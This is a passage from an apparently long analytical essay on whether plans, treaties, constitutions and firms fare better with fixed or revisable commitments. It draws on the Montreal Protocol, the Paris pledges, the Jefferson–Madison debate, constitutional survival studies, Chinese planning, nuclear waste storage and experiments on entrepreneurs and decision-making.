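Deterrent threats already have this form, since they name an event and a response. But a rule can cover only events its writers imagined, and it works only if people follow it. For example, the EU's carbon market has a reserve that withdraws surplus allowances at a set rate, and the July proposal would cut that rate from 24% to 12%. A rule also doesn't help a firm that has waited for a trigger while its rival was building.

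Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules simple, so that people notice when a policymaker breaks them, and delaying any change by two years. Two years' notice might be enough for people who set wages annually, but it offers little protection to a company whose furnace must run for 20 years.

An escape clause doesn't need to list the events that allow its use if using it has a price. Suppose protecting the houses is worth 100 and the government has to forfeit 50 whenever it builds a dam. It will then build only when the dam costs less than 50, which is the same result as under the rule. The forfeit need not be a loss to society if somebody else receives it.

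Schelling noticed that the parties to such arrangements can renegotiate them. When the dam costs 80, building it would save the government 20. The recipient of the forfeit gets nothing if there is no dam, and so might accept 10 to waive it. Households who foresaw this would move in. Schelling's remedies are to owe the money to many people, who would be expensive to bring together, or to an institution whose reputation depends on never renegotiating. An opponent who knows the size of the forfeit also knows how far to push. If the house buyer stood to forfeit only $3,000, the seller could hold out for almost $17,000.

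For investors, the payment can work like insurance. Bruegel suggests carbon contracts for difference, under which a government and a company agree on a benchmark carbon price, and one pays the other when the actual price differs from it. If the benchmark were €100 a tonne and the price fell to €60, the government would pay the company €40 a tonne. The government could still change the emissions cap, but it would have to compensate the company if the price fell as a result. Compensation deters interested parties from lobbying for a lower price only if they bear the cost. If taxpayers pay, a company without a contract still has good reason to lobby.

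Governments often fix a goal and leave the means open to revision, but this offers less protection than it seems to. The European Commission says that its July proposal maintains the EU's target of a 90% cut in emissions by 2040. To help meet the target, the proposal would consider foreign carbon credits and let companies use 250 million tonnes of carbon removals within the EU. A company with a new furnace earns its return from the carbon price, so the unchanged target may do little to protect its investment. The target does give critics something to measure the changes against, which makes it harder to weaken the commitment unnoticed.

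A fixed goal can cause time inconsistency. If a government promises to protect everyone from floods, households can settle on a flood plain and rely on the government to build a dam. If it promised to keep the plain empty instead, they could not count on the dam.

A commitment can forbid changes in one direction only, as in a treaty whose limits can be tightened but not loosened, or a minimum carbon price that can rise but never fall. This protects investors from the reversal they fear and blocks companies that want weaker rules. It also prevents governments from loosening a policy that turns out to be too strict.

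That makes governments more cautious at the start. Suppose a government must set a minimum carbon price now and will learn next year whether the right level is €50 or €150, which are equally likely. Each year's loss is the square of the gap between the price and the right level. If the government can revise the price freely, it should begin at €100. If it can only raise the price, it should begin at about €83, because it might be stuck with a price that is too high. Each increase is then irreversible, so the government has the same reason to hold back as Pindyck's factory owner.

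## Plans, treaties and constitutions designed to be revised

A government that can tighten a policy but never relax it has reason to begin cautiously. The governments that agreed the first worldwide limits on CFCs in 1987 also began cautiously, although they were free to tighten or relax the limits later. Within five years they had twice agreed to make them much stricter.

### Limits that countries can tighten without a new treaty

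The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limited CFCs, gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and that manufacturers then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Industrial countries were to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. The parties could cancel the last cut by a two-thirds vote, as long as the countries in that majority accounted for at least two thirds of consumption. Producers could exceed their production limit by up to 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries.

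The parties never cancelled the last step. Instead, they replaced the whole schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. These are the limits for industrial countries, as a percentage of 1986 consumption:

| Year | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

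Under the original text, a country could have used a total of about six times its 1986 consumption between 1995 and 2004. The London schedule cut this total to about one and a half times 1986 consumption, and the Copenhagen schedule cut it to a quarter of 1986 consumption, apart from exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries had later deadlines.

The parties could move this fast because they do not need a new round of ratification to change the limits on a substance the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus and can vote if that fails. Under the treaty clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, such a decision, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Copenhagen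 meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment adding other chemicals. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments bound all parties from September 1993, while the amendment came into force only in June 1994, and only for countries that had ratified it.

Countries have since eliminated about 99% of their use of ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. The revision procedure was only part of the reason. The evidence against CFCs became much stronger in the late 1980s, and the London meeting set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes in the late 1980s, which they could sell sooner if the old products disappeared faster, whereas most of the companies asking for changes to the European carbon market wanted weaker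 rules. A ban in 1987 would have protected the ozone layer better than any of these schedules, but the negotiators could not agree on one. They could accept a weak first step partly because it left later steps open.

### Kyoto's targets and the Paris pledges

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, gave industrial countries fixed emission targets for 2008 to 2012, which averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. For any later period, the parties had to negotiate new targets and then ratify them. In December 2012 they agreed targets for 2013 to 2020, but ratification took so long that these came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

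The countries that stayed in Kyoto's first round met their binding targets, some by buying credits from abroad. But the United States never ratified the treaty, Canada withdrew, and developing countries had no targets to meet, so global emissions kept rising.

The 2015 Paris Agreement fixes a shared temperature goal and a timetable, and leaves nearly everything else open. Each government writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and replaces it every five years with one that is supposed to go further. Other countries cannot overrule its pledge by vote, and it faces no penalty for missing its target.

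New pledges, covering the years to 2035, were due in February 2025. Most governments missed that deadline, and more than 130 countries also missed a later one in September, according to *Current National Climate Pledges Fall Far Short of What Is Needed* (2025). The World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2025) reports that only 64 countries, with about 30% of global emissions, had submitted pledges by the end of September. The approaching annual climate summit in November prompted many more submissions. UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 128 parties by the end of the year, with about 78% of emissions, and expected more than 60 others to follow in 2026. India and Argentina were the only G20 members that had not submitted pledges.

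The pledges were modest. In a November projection covering 113 parties, the UN estimated that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12% below their 2019 level, according to Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 43% by 2030. The 12% figure also depends on guesses about countries that had not filed a pledge. According to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and Observers*, the UN climate secretariat tried several, from constant emissions to a steady path towards each country's long-term target, and got similar results.

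There is some evidence that governments set their pledges by working back from their long-term targets. In the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), the first 64 parties' combined emissions for 2035 lie roughly on a straight line from their expected level in 2030 to net zero, which most plan to reach by 2050. This also means they accepted their 2030 level as the starting point, and most of the shortfall is already present at that level.

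The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle has kept nearly every country writing pledges, which the Kyoto Protocol did not do. But under Paris each government revises only its own pledge, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol revise a shared limit, and a majority can bind the rest. A government that would cut emissions further if others did too can't make its Paris pledge conditional on a vote that would bind them. Fossil fuels are also much harder to replace than CFCs were, so the Montreal procedure might have achieved little for the climate even if countries had accepted it.

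### Should laws expire?

Both treaties leave the existing rules in force until someone changes them. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions and laws should instead expire unless renewed. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden it for the next. In his view, the dead have no rights over the earth, so no generation can bind its successors with its debts or laws.

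Generations overlap, so Jefferson had to decide when one replaces another. He used a French table of deaths to model a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and the population stays the same size. It has 348,417 people over 21, and half of them will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. By then, people who have since come of age make up half of all adults. Jefferson rounded this up and concluded that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years. The term depends on how long people live. It would be 30 years if everyone lived to 81 and there were the same number of people at every age.

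He tested the principle with a hypothetical loan. Suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed money to spend on eating and drinking, and promised to pay no interest for 19 years and 12⅝% a year forever after. A lender who wanted 5% a year would ask for these terms, because a debt growing at that rate reaches about 2.5 times its original size in 19 years, and 5% of the larger debt is about 12⅝% of the original loan. The borrowers would have enjoyed all the money and left their successors to pay all the interest.

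Jefferson expected people to object that a new generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He replied that repeal is much harder than it looks, because representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass various checks. If a law expires automatically, the people who benefit from it have to get it renewed.

Madison answered in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He thought that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, that each expiry would create new factions, and that a country might fail to agree on a replacement and be left without a government. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so they would lapse too. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily for a distant return. This is close to the problem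 of time inconsistency, although the property owners Madison describes fear a deadlock as much as a deliberate change of policy.

He also disputed the principle, arguing that the living inherit improvements as well as debts, and that borrowing to fight off a conquest may benefit people for generations. Obligations can therefore pass from one generation to the next as long as they don't exceed the benefits the earlier one handed on.

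Madison's best point against Jefferson is that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one. Suppose a country has 100 laws, of which 90 still have majority support, and deadlock stops the legislature from acting on one law in five. If all the laws expire, the country loses 18 that it wants. If they stay in force until repealed, it keeps two that it does not want. Expiry is then better only if keeping a bad law does more than nine times as much harm as losing a good one. That could be true of emergency police powers, but it seems unlikely for property laws.

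Michigan's compromise avoids much of both problems. Every 16 years, voters automatically decide whether to hold a convention to revise the state's constitution, so legislators can't keep the question off the ballot. If voters refuse, the constitution stays in force. If they agree, they still have to approve whatever the convention proposes. They refused by wide margins in 1978, 1994 and 2010, according to Bridge Michigan (2025). WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that they refused again in November 2026. They overwhelmingly approved the campaign finance limits the same day, so they did not oppose all change. The four refusals could mean that voters are content with the constitution, or that they don't trust the people who would rewrite it. Either way, the reviews have cost little and have not interrupted the state's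 government.

### Do constitutions last longer if people can amend them?

Most national constitutions do not last much longer than the 19 years Jefferson wanted. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, ranging from about 10 in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in western Europe. About 7% did not last two years, and only 19% were expected to last 50. The book that followed in 2009, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

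The researchers wanted to know whether constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend. The same political upheavals may cause both amendments and replacements, so the researchers measured ease of amendment from each constitution's amendment procedure instead of counting its amendments. They first estimated how features of the procedure, such as the size of the majority required and the number of bodies that must agree, affect the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then calculated that chance for each constitution as if everything except its procedure were average.

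On this measure, constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder to amend. The estimates account for coups, defeat in war, wealth, ethnic divisions and several other factors. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end in a given year, while giving courts the power to review laws cut the risk by over 40%, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

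Part of the gap between 70% and 13% may come from how the researchers defined survival. They counted a change as an amendment if people followed the existing procedure and as a replacement if they did not. South Korea, for example, has completely overhauled its constitution through formal amendments. An easy amendment procedure can therefore let a country change its constitution fundamentally while the constitution still counts as surviving. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since amended constitutions usually stayed almost identical to the earlier version, while replacements differed a great deal.

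Countries choose their own amendment rules. Politicians who trust one another may agree to an easy procedure and would have kept their constitution anyway, while those who expect a fight may demand a difficult one. Researchers could not assign procedures at random, and the study's controls measure trust only indirectly.

Two of the researchers later lost confidence in the measure. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that the amendment rule predicted constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) reports that they acknowledged flaws in their earlier work, which other scholars had severely criticised. If the written rules are a poor guide to how easily people amend a constitution in practice,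 the 70% and 13% may largely reflect differences in politics. The newer measure also has a weakness, because a country that copies its old amendment rule into its new constitution might keep amending at the same rate due to the rule rather than the culture.

A constitution's survival can also be a poor sign of success, because an easy amendment procedure can save it by removing a limit it was meant to enforce. Elkins and colleagues explain the link between flexibility and survival partly by pointing to presidents who want more power than the constitution allows. In Brazil in 1937, Getúlio Vargas faced a ban on his re-election and declared the constitution void. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their term limits lifted by amendment, and their constitutions survived.

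Norway has tried to put some principles beyond amendment. Its parliament can change particular provisions of the 1814 constitution but not its "spirit". Amendments must be proposed before an election and approved by two thirds of parliament after it. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count 316 amendments in 67 different years. These gradually turned a monarchy with a small electorate into a parliamentary democracy, gave women the vote in 1913, and admitted Jews to the country in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956. "Spirit" is vague enough to allow all this, so the restriction may have mattered less than the habit of frequent small changes.

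### Soviet targets and Chinese trials

Soviet planners changed their targets often, although they are the usual example of people who stuck to a fixed plan. The first five-year plan, which began in 1928, called for 10 million tonnes of pig iron a year by its end. In 1930 the leadership raised this to 17 million. Output in 1932 was about 6 million. The leaders revised the plan based on what they wanted, when the results should have led them to lower it.

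Factory managers had good reason to hide those results. If a factory exceeded its target, planners usually raised the next one, so managers learned to understate what they could produce. Frequent revision made this worse, because at each review the planners used the managers' own reports against them. The planners also had few market prices to show them what was scarce.

China kept the five-year plan but changed how officials use it. Sebastian Heilmann and Oliver Melton, in *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (2013), describe a continuous cycle in which central officials set priorities, let some cities or provinces try out policies, and extend the ones that seem to work. They also evaluate each plan about halfway through and use the findings to adjust it and draft the next one. Since 2006 the plans have also distinguished a few binding targets, which officials are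 responsible for meeting, from others that officials only expect the economy to reach.

Binding targets can cause trouble even in a flexible plan. China's plan for 2006 to 2010 called for a 20% cut in energy use per unit of output. As the deadline approached, some local governments cut off electricity to factories and even homes. China reported a cut of 19.1%, but that figure overstates how much more efficient its economy had become.

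A policy that succeeds in a local trial can also disappoint elsewhere. Shaoda Wang and David Yang, in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), studied more than 600 of these trials and found that over 80% were in areas richer than average. Local leaders, whose promotion might depend on the result, also put in effort that others would not repeat when the policy spread. The economist Barry Naughton, commenting on Heilmann and Melton's article, was more sceptical than they were about how much the plans achieve. China's economy grew fastest while its planners were giving up control to markets, so growth alone is not enough to show that planning works.

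China's current five-year plan covers 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's leadership adopted recommendations for it in October 2025, and the priorities include advanced manufacturing, technological self-reliance and stronger domestic demand. If officials keep to their usual timetable, they will evaluate the plan in 2028. The party reviews its own work, and critics inside the country have little chance to say publicly that a priority was wrong. Mid-term evaluation is therefore more likely to correct the means than the goals.

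### When to close a nuclear waste store

Economic planners can replace a poor plan after five years, but used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The people who bury it have to plan for a period longer than any institution has lasted.

In 2007 the Canadian government accepted a plan for managing used nuclear fuel called adaptive phased management. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear power companies had set up, had proposed it. Under the plan, the fuel will go into a repository deep in stable rock, in a community that has agreed to host it, but the pace and design can change. At each stage, the organisation has to show regulators and the public that it is ready for the next one. Workers will be able to retrieve the fuel for a long time after they put it underground, and a later generation will decide when to seal the repository.

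Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization took 14 years to choose a site for its used-fuel repository. In November 2024 it selected one in north-western Ontario, after the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and the town of Ignace had agreed to go forward. Both communities could have refused, and others had dropped out during the search. The organisation expects to start placing fuel there in the 2040s, so the decision to close the repository will probably come well into the next century. The search shows that a staged process can produce a site, but nobody has reached the later decision points, so it is too early to know whether anyone will use them well.

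Supporters of retrievable storage argue that later people may find a fault in the repository, a better way to treat the waste, or a use for the fuel. Supporters of early closure answer that keeping the repository open also requires those people to guard it, pump out water, maintain the shafts and keep staff who know how to do all this. The generation that used the electricity can pay for closure, but it can't guarantee that anyone will be there to do the work. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a society stops looking after the site, the chance that it stops within 300 years is 26%.

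After closure, people could still retrieve the waste by digging down again at great expense. Closing the repository therefore carries a small chance of a very expensive excavation, while keeping it open means depending on later institutions for a long time. Keeping it open seems justified while monitoring could still reveal something that would change the decision. After that, each further decade adds risk and brings little benefit. The Canadian plan would be stronger if it set a default closure date and required later people to give a reason for any delay, although they could ignore the date.

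### What the lasting arrangements share

What happens when people fail to agree matters as much as how often they meet:

| Arrangement | Fixed | Open to revision | Who revises it, and when | If they don't agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | List of substances, unless countries ratify an amendment | Limits and dates | Parties, at yearly meetings | Old limits continue |
| Kyoto Protocol | Targets for one period | Targets for the next | Parties, by ratified amendment | Targets run out |
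| Paris Agreement | Temperature goal and timetable | National pledges | Each government, every five years | Each country does what it chooses |
| Jefferson's proposal | Nothing beyond 19 years | All laws | Each new majority, every 19 years | Laws lapse |
| Michigan's constitution | Date of the question | The whole constitution | Voters, every 16 years | Constitution continues |
| Norway's constitution | Its "spirit" | Particular provisions | Parliament, after an election | Constitution continues |
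| China's five-year plans | A few binding targets | Policies and other targets | Officials, midway and every five years | Party leadership decides |
| Canada's waste plan | Burial in deep rock | Pace, design and closure | The waste organisation, regulators and later generations | Repository stays open |

The Montreal Protocol and the two constitutions allow substantial changes through a procedure agreed in advance, and the old rules stay in force until they are changed. Kyoto's targets, by contrast, expired while governments were still ratifying the next ones. Setting a date for review seems to matter less. The Dutch Delta Programme's reassessments and the Paris pledges both follow a schedule, but governments can't be made to offer more than they want to just because a review is due.

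This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because surviving institutions are much easier to find than failed ones. Most failed constitutions also had an amendment procedure and stayed in force until somebody replaced them. Elkins and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting failed constitutions as well as surviving ones, but few writers on treaties or plans have done the same. Ginsburg and Melton note that of the 37 national constitutions written between 1789 and 1814, only the American and Norwegian ones survive. Norwegians have made hundreds of amendments through a fairly easy procedure, while Americans have made 27 through one of the hardest and have left much of the updating to judges. Studied alone, the two cases would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether easy amendment helps a constitution last.

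## What studies of firms, projects and individuals show

Researchers have far more firms to compare than constitutions or flood barriers, and they can randomly assign founders to different kinds of training. But most studies of firms test whether planning helps, and very few test whether revising the plan helps.

### Firms that plan do somewhat better

In most of these studies, strategic planning means analysing the organisation and its surroundings, comparing options, setting goals and writing down how to reach them. Across 31 studies of firms and public bodies, 87 correlations between planning and performance average about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If planning and performance both follow bell curves, about 57% of the organisations that plan more than average also perform better than average, compared with about 43% of those that plan less.

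TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023) describes a larger meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Across its 183 samples, too, firms that plan tend to do better, especially manufacturers. The relationship is about equally strong for different types of planning and has not weakened over time.

In *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) found that planning helped small firms, but helped new ones less than established ones. This may be because new firms have little experience to base a plan on. They recommend planning and learning at the same time.

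These results count against the view that planning is useless. If five-year plans were as meaningless as Perry Chen says, the firms that wrote them should have done no better than the rest, or slightly worse because of the wasted time. But planning may not have caused these firms' success. Profitable firms can afford planners, and managers who plan well may also do everything else well. Managers also often rated their planning and their performance in the same questionnaire. When researchers took the two from separate sources, the correlation was roughly 0.16 lower, which is a large drop relative to a correlation of 0.23.

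The results also do not show that plans should be fixed. The studies mostly measure how thoroughly managers prepare a plan, not how long they keep to it, so a firm that rewrites its strategy every year can score as highly as one that follows the same strategy for a decade.

Planning may even help by persuading people to give up. IESE's *The power of planning for entrepreneurs* (2015) reports on a study by Brian McCann and Govert Vroom, using a survey that followed American entrepreneurs over time. Planning helped founders judge their chances of success more accurately. A founder who discovers while planning that the business will probably fail has gained a lot from the plan, even though nobody should carry it out. Hanson similarly argues that a plan can be worth making even if it is wrong.

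### Teaching founders to test their assumptions

Random assignment removes the worry that better managers simply plan more. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) reports a trial with 116 Italian startups, whose founders all attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea could work. One group also learned to work like scientists by writing down why their idea should succeed, deriving predictions from this, testing them rigorously and changing their minds if the predictions failed. The other founders used their own intuition to decide how to apply the training.

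Innovation Growth Lab reports that 40% of the scientifically trained founders gave up their project within nine months, compared with 35% of the others. Of the trained founders, 49% pivoted (made a major change to what the firm offers or to whom) at least once, compared with 21% of the others.

The difference in closures was small enough to be chance. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Research assistants telephoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months. The training had these effects:

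| Outcome | Effect of scientific training |
|---|---|
| Closing the project | 9.8 percentage points more likely |
| Total number of pivots | No clear effect |
| Exactly one pivot | 8.3 points more likely |
| More than two pivots | 3.7 points less likely |
| Revenue | €6,999 higher on average |

The effect on closures appeared in all three new trials, and trained founders closed their projects about 2.7 weeks earlier. The first trial's most striking result, an increase in the number of pivots, did not reappear. Trained founders changed course about as often as the others on average, but they were more likely to change once and less likely to change repeatedly, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of whether people are learning.

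Closing a firm is the right decision only if the firm was a bad idea. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, studied 382 of the founders and found that the trained ones judged the value of their projects more accurately. They also lowered their expectations sooner, had more new ideas afterwards, and turned a larger share of their projects into working ventures. This suggests that most of the trained founders' extra closures were sensible.

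The revenue result is much weaker. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million, which raised its group's average by about €3,900. Because revenues varied so widely, a simple comparison of the two groups would show a gap as large as €6,999 about one time in four even if the training did nothing. Camuffo and colleagues put this chance at 3%, after adjusting for differences between instructors and treating firms that shared an instructor and a type of training as one cluster. Clustering in this way can overstate a result's certainty when there are few clusters.

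The result for the 261 London firms depends on the measure. Trained founders earned about €12,200 more on average, but Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz (2026) note in *Unleashing the value of a “scientific approach” to entrepreneurship* that they did slightly worse when researchers compared the logarithm of revenue, which reduces the influence of a few very high earners. Either difference could be due to chance.

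The London average also combines opposite effects in two kinds of firm. Novelli and Spina (2024) report in *Making business model decisions like scientists* that the training raised revenue for founders who regarded their business model as settled and lowered it for those who were still deciding. Interviews suggested this was because founders with a settled model used the training to refine the details, while undecided founders reopened basic questions and put off acting. This fits the idea of fixing a few important choices and revising the rest. But Novelli and Spina could not assign settled business models at random, and nine months may be too short for the undecided founders' rethinking to raise revenue.

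*Causal Reasoning and Performance* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace, 2025) reports another set of trials, which tested whether experiments are enough without a theory behind them. Across eight countries, founders who learned to develop a theory and test it had 1.7 times the sales growth of those who learned only to test, and of those who learned neither. Testing alone brought no significant benefit in the short term. This is some evidence against Venkatesh Rao's advice to run many small experiments and look at most two steps ahead. Rao could fairly reply that his method depends on rare, large successes, which a short trial would probably miss.

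The trials share two weaknesses. Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, some of whom belong to that group, acknowledge this. The trials also had no comparison group of founders who had to stick to a fixed plan, so although they provide good evidence that people can learn to revise better, they did not test revising a plan against keeping it fixed.

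### Why large projects are costly to revise

A founder may be able to pivot by rewriting a website, but the builders of a half-finished dam have few such options. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Average cost overruns, after inflation, varied enormously:

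| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Tunnels | 37% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Flyvbjerg advises planners to plan slowly and build fast, trying out a design repeatedly in drawings, models and simulations, where a mistake costs little. A change during construction can leave crews idle, delay other contractors and force builders to tear down finished work. Work on the Sydney Opera House began in 1959, before the engineers knew how to build its roof. Builders later had to demolish and replace columns that were too weak for the final design. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, and cost A$102 million instead of the A$7 million first estimated.

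This limits the case for flexibility. People should be free to revise a large project until construction starts, and should then change as little as possible. Factories that freeze the near part of a production schedule follow similar reasoning. But Flyvbjerg's advice doesn't favour settling decisions decades ahead, because a slow design phase consists largely of revisions, and fast construction shortens the lead time, so people can decide later.

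Flyvbjerg also recommends building large things from many copies of a small one, as solar and wind farms do. Builders can then improve each copy using what they learned from the last. If costs fall by 10% every time the number built doubles, the 64th turbine will cost 53% as much as the first. Unlike the builders of a harbour barrier, the owner can also stop early, because a wind farm with 20 of its 64 turbines still produces electricity.

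The comparison between types of project is only rough evidence for building in modules, because a solar farm is simpler than a reactor in many other ways. France built dozens of nuclear reactors to a few standard designs, but Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that construction costs still rose. Later researchers with more complete cost data found a smaller increase. Repetition may help less when each copy is huge and takes years to build.

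Peter Love and other critics have also disputed the size of the overruns. They argue that overruns are much larger when measured from an early budget than from the price in the construction contract. The contract price is a fairer test of the builder. But a government uses the early budget to decide whether to go ahead, so Flyvbjerg's decision to measure from it is more useful for judging that choice. His projects are also not a random sample, since he could include only those with usable records.

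### Holding on too long and keeping too much open

People may stay with a failing plan even when they could easily change it. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) describes an experiment in which 240 business students played a manager with research money to invest. Some first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a previous manager had made the choice. They all then saw how the division had performed and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, more than any other group. Staw had expected this, because people want to justify their earlier decisions. Researchers call the pattern escalation of commitment.

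Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled decades of studies and found that people tend to invest more in a failing course of action if they were responsible for choosing it or have already spent a lot on it. But J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) found little sign of this effect when they asked people to make advertising and product-design decisions.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Professional basketball teams in the United States take turns picking new players, and an early pick is valuable. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early, after allowing for how well those players performed. Camerer and Weber (1999) reanalysed the question and found a smaller effect. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015), using a different method, found no effect. Escalation is probably real, but its size in ordinary organisations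 is uncertain.

Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) tested ways to reduce escalation of commitment. People escalated less if they had set in advance a minimum result below which they would change course, or if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. Both findings support setting triggers for revising a plan in advance. Staw's original experiment also suggests that people who did not choose a plan should review it.

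People can make the opposite mistake by giving something up to keep options that are worth nothing. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had 157 people play a computer game with three doors and 100 clicks each. A click inside a room paid about 3 cents on average, while a click to change rooms paid nothing. In one version, all the doors stayed available, while in the other, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere and vanished after 15 clicks unless the player went back to it.

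All the rooms paid the same on average, so players would have earned most by choosing one and staying there. They changed rooms 7.5 times when the doors were permanent, which cost them 8% of their possible earnings, and 16.7 times when the doors could vanish, which cost them 14%.

Some of this switching was sensible, because the players did not know what the rooms paid. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some players that the rooms' average payoffs were equal. The other doors have no option value for a player who knows this and wants only to earn as much as possible. Players with more information switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. Each group had only about 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in the threat's effect.

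Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, repeated the game with nine doors and 300 clicks. People again gave up earnings to keep doors from vanishing. When all the rooms paid the same on average, they typically kept four to six doors open until the end. When some rooms paid five times as much as others, they kept only one to three. This is more encouraging, since real options usually differ in value, but it comes from just 32 people.

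People may hold on to failing projects and useless options for the same reason. Shin and Ariely's last experiment suggested that players disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility, and a manager may keep funding a project partly to avoid admitting a loss. An organisation that wants to stay flexible therefore needs to practise closing options as well as keeping them. For example, London's planners could name in advance the findings that would lead them to release land held for a barrier site.

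Being able to change a decision can also make people less happy with it. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), had photography students make two prints and keep one. Students who could swap their print over the next few days liked it less than those whose choice was final. People did not foresee this, and tended to prefer being able to swap. Lottie Bullens and colleagues (2011) found a possible reason. People who could reverse a decision kept thinking about it, which left them with less working memory for other tasks.

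These experiments measured how people felt and thought about small choices, and a less contented planner may still get better results. Still, they suggest that leaving everything permanently open has a drawback. Officials who know a decision will stand until the next review can concentrate on carrying it out. But a review date may not remove the drawback entirely, since Gilbert and Ebert's students were less content even with a choice they could change for only a few days.

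The evidence that people benefit from binding themselves has weakened too. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people proofread better with evenly spaced deadlines imposed by the researchers than with a single deadline at the end. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the study and found that changing the deadlines made almost no difference to performance.

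### The missing long-term comparison

No study has randomly assigned organisations to fixed or revisable plans and followed them for decades. The founder trials come closest, but they lasted 16 months at most and left every founder free to revise. The door game lasted about 15 minutes. The studies of established firms and large projects cover longer periods, but the managers chose how to plan, so differences in skill, wealth or the difficulty of the work could explain the results.

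A proper trial would be very hard to run. If about half of all firms survived for 20 years, researchers would need roughly 1,600 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in survival. They would also have to persuade half of the owners to keep following a plan after it had clearly stopped working. Few owners would agree to that, and asking them to do it might be unethical. Cities and countries are too few, and differ too much, for a trial like this.

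Some American states require local governments to update their land-use plans at set intervals, which differ between states. Researchers could compare towns on either side of a state border over several decades to see whether frequent mandatory reviews change what gets built or mostly produce new documents. The evidence would be weaker than from random assignment, because other laws also change at the border.

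## Leaving choices about the far future to later generations

Nobody can run even that kind of comparison on humanity's long-run future, because there is only one, so philosophers who write about it have to rely on argument. Some of the best known think people alive today should settle as little of that future as they can.

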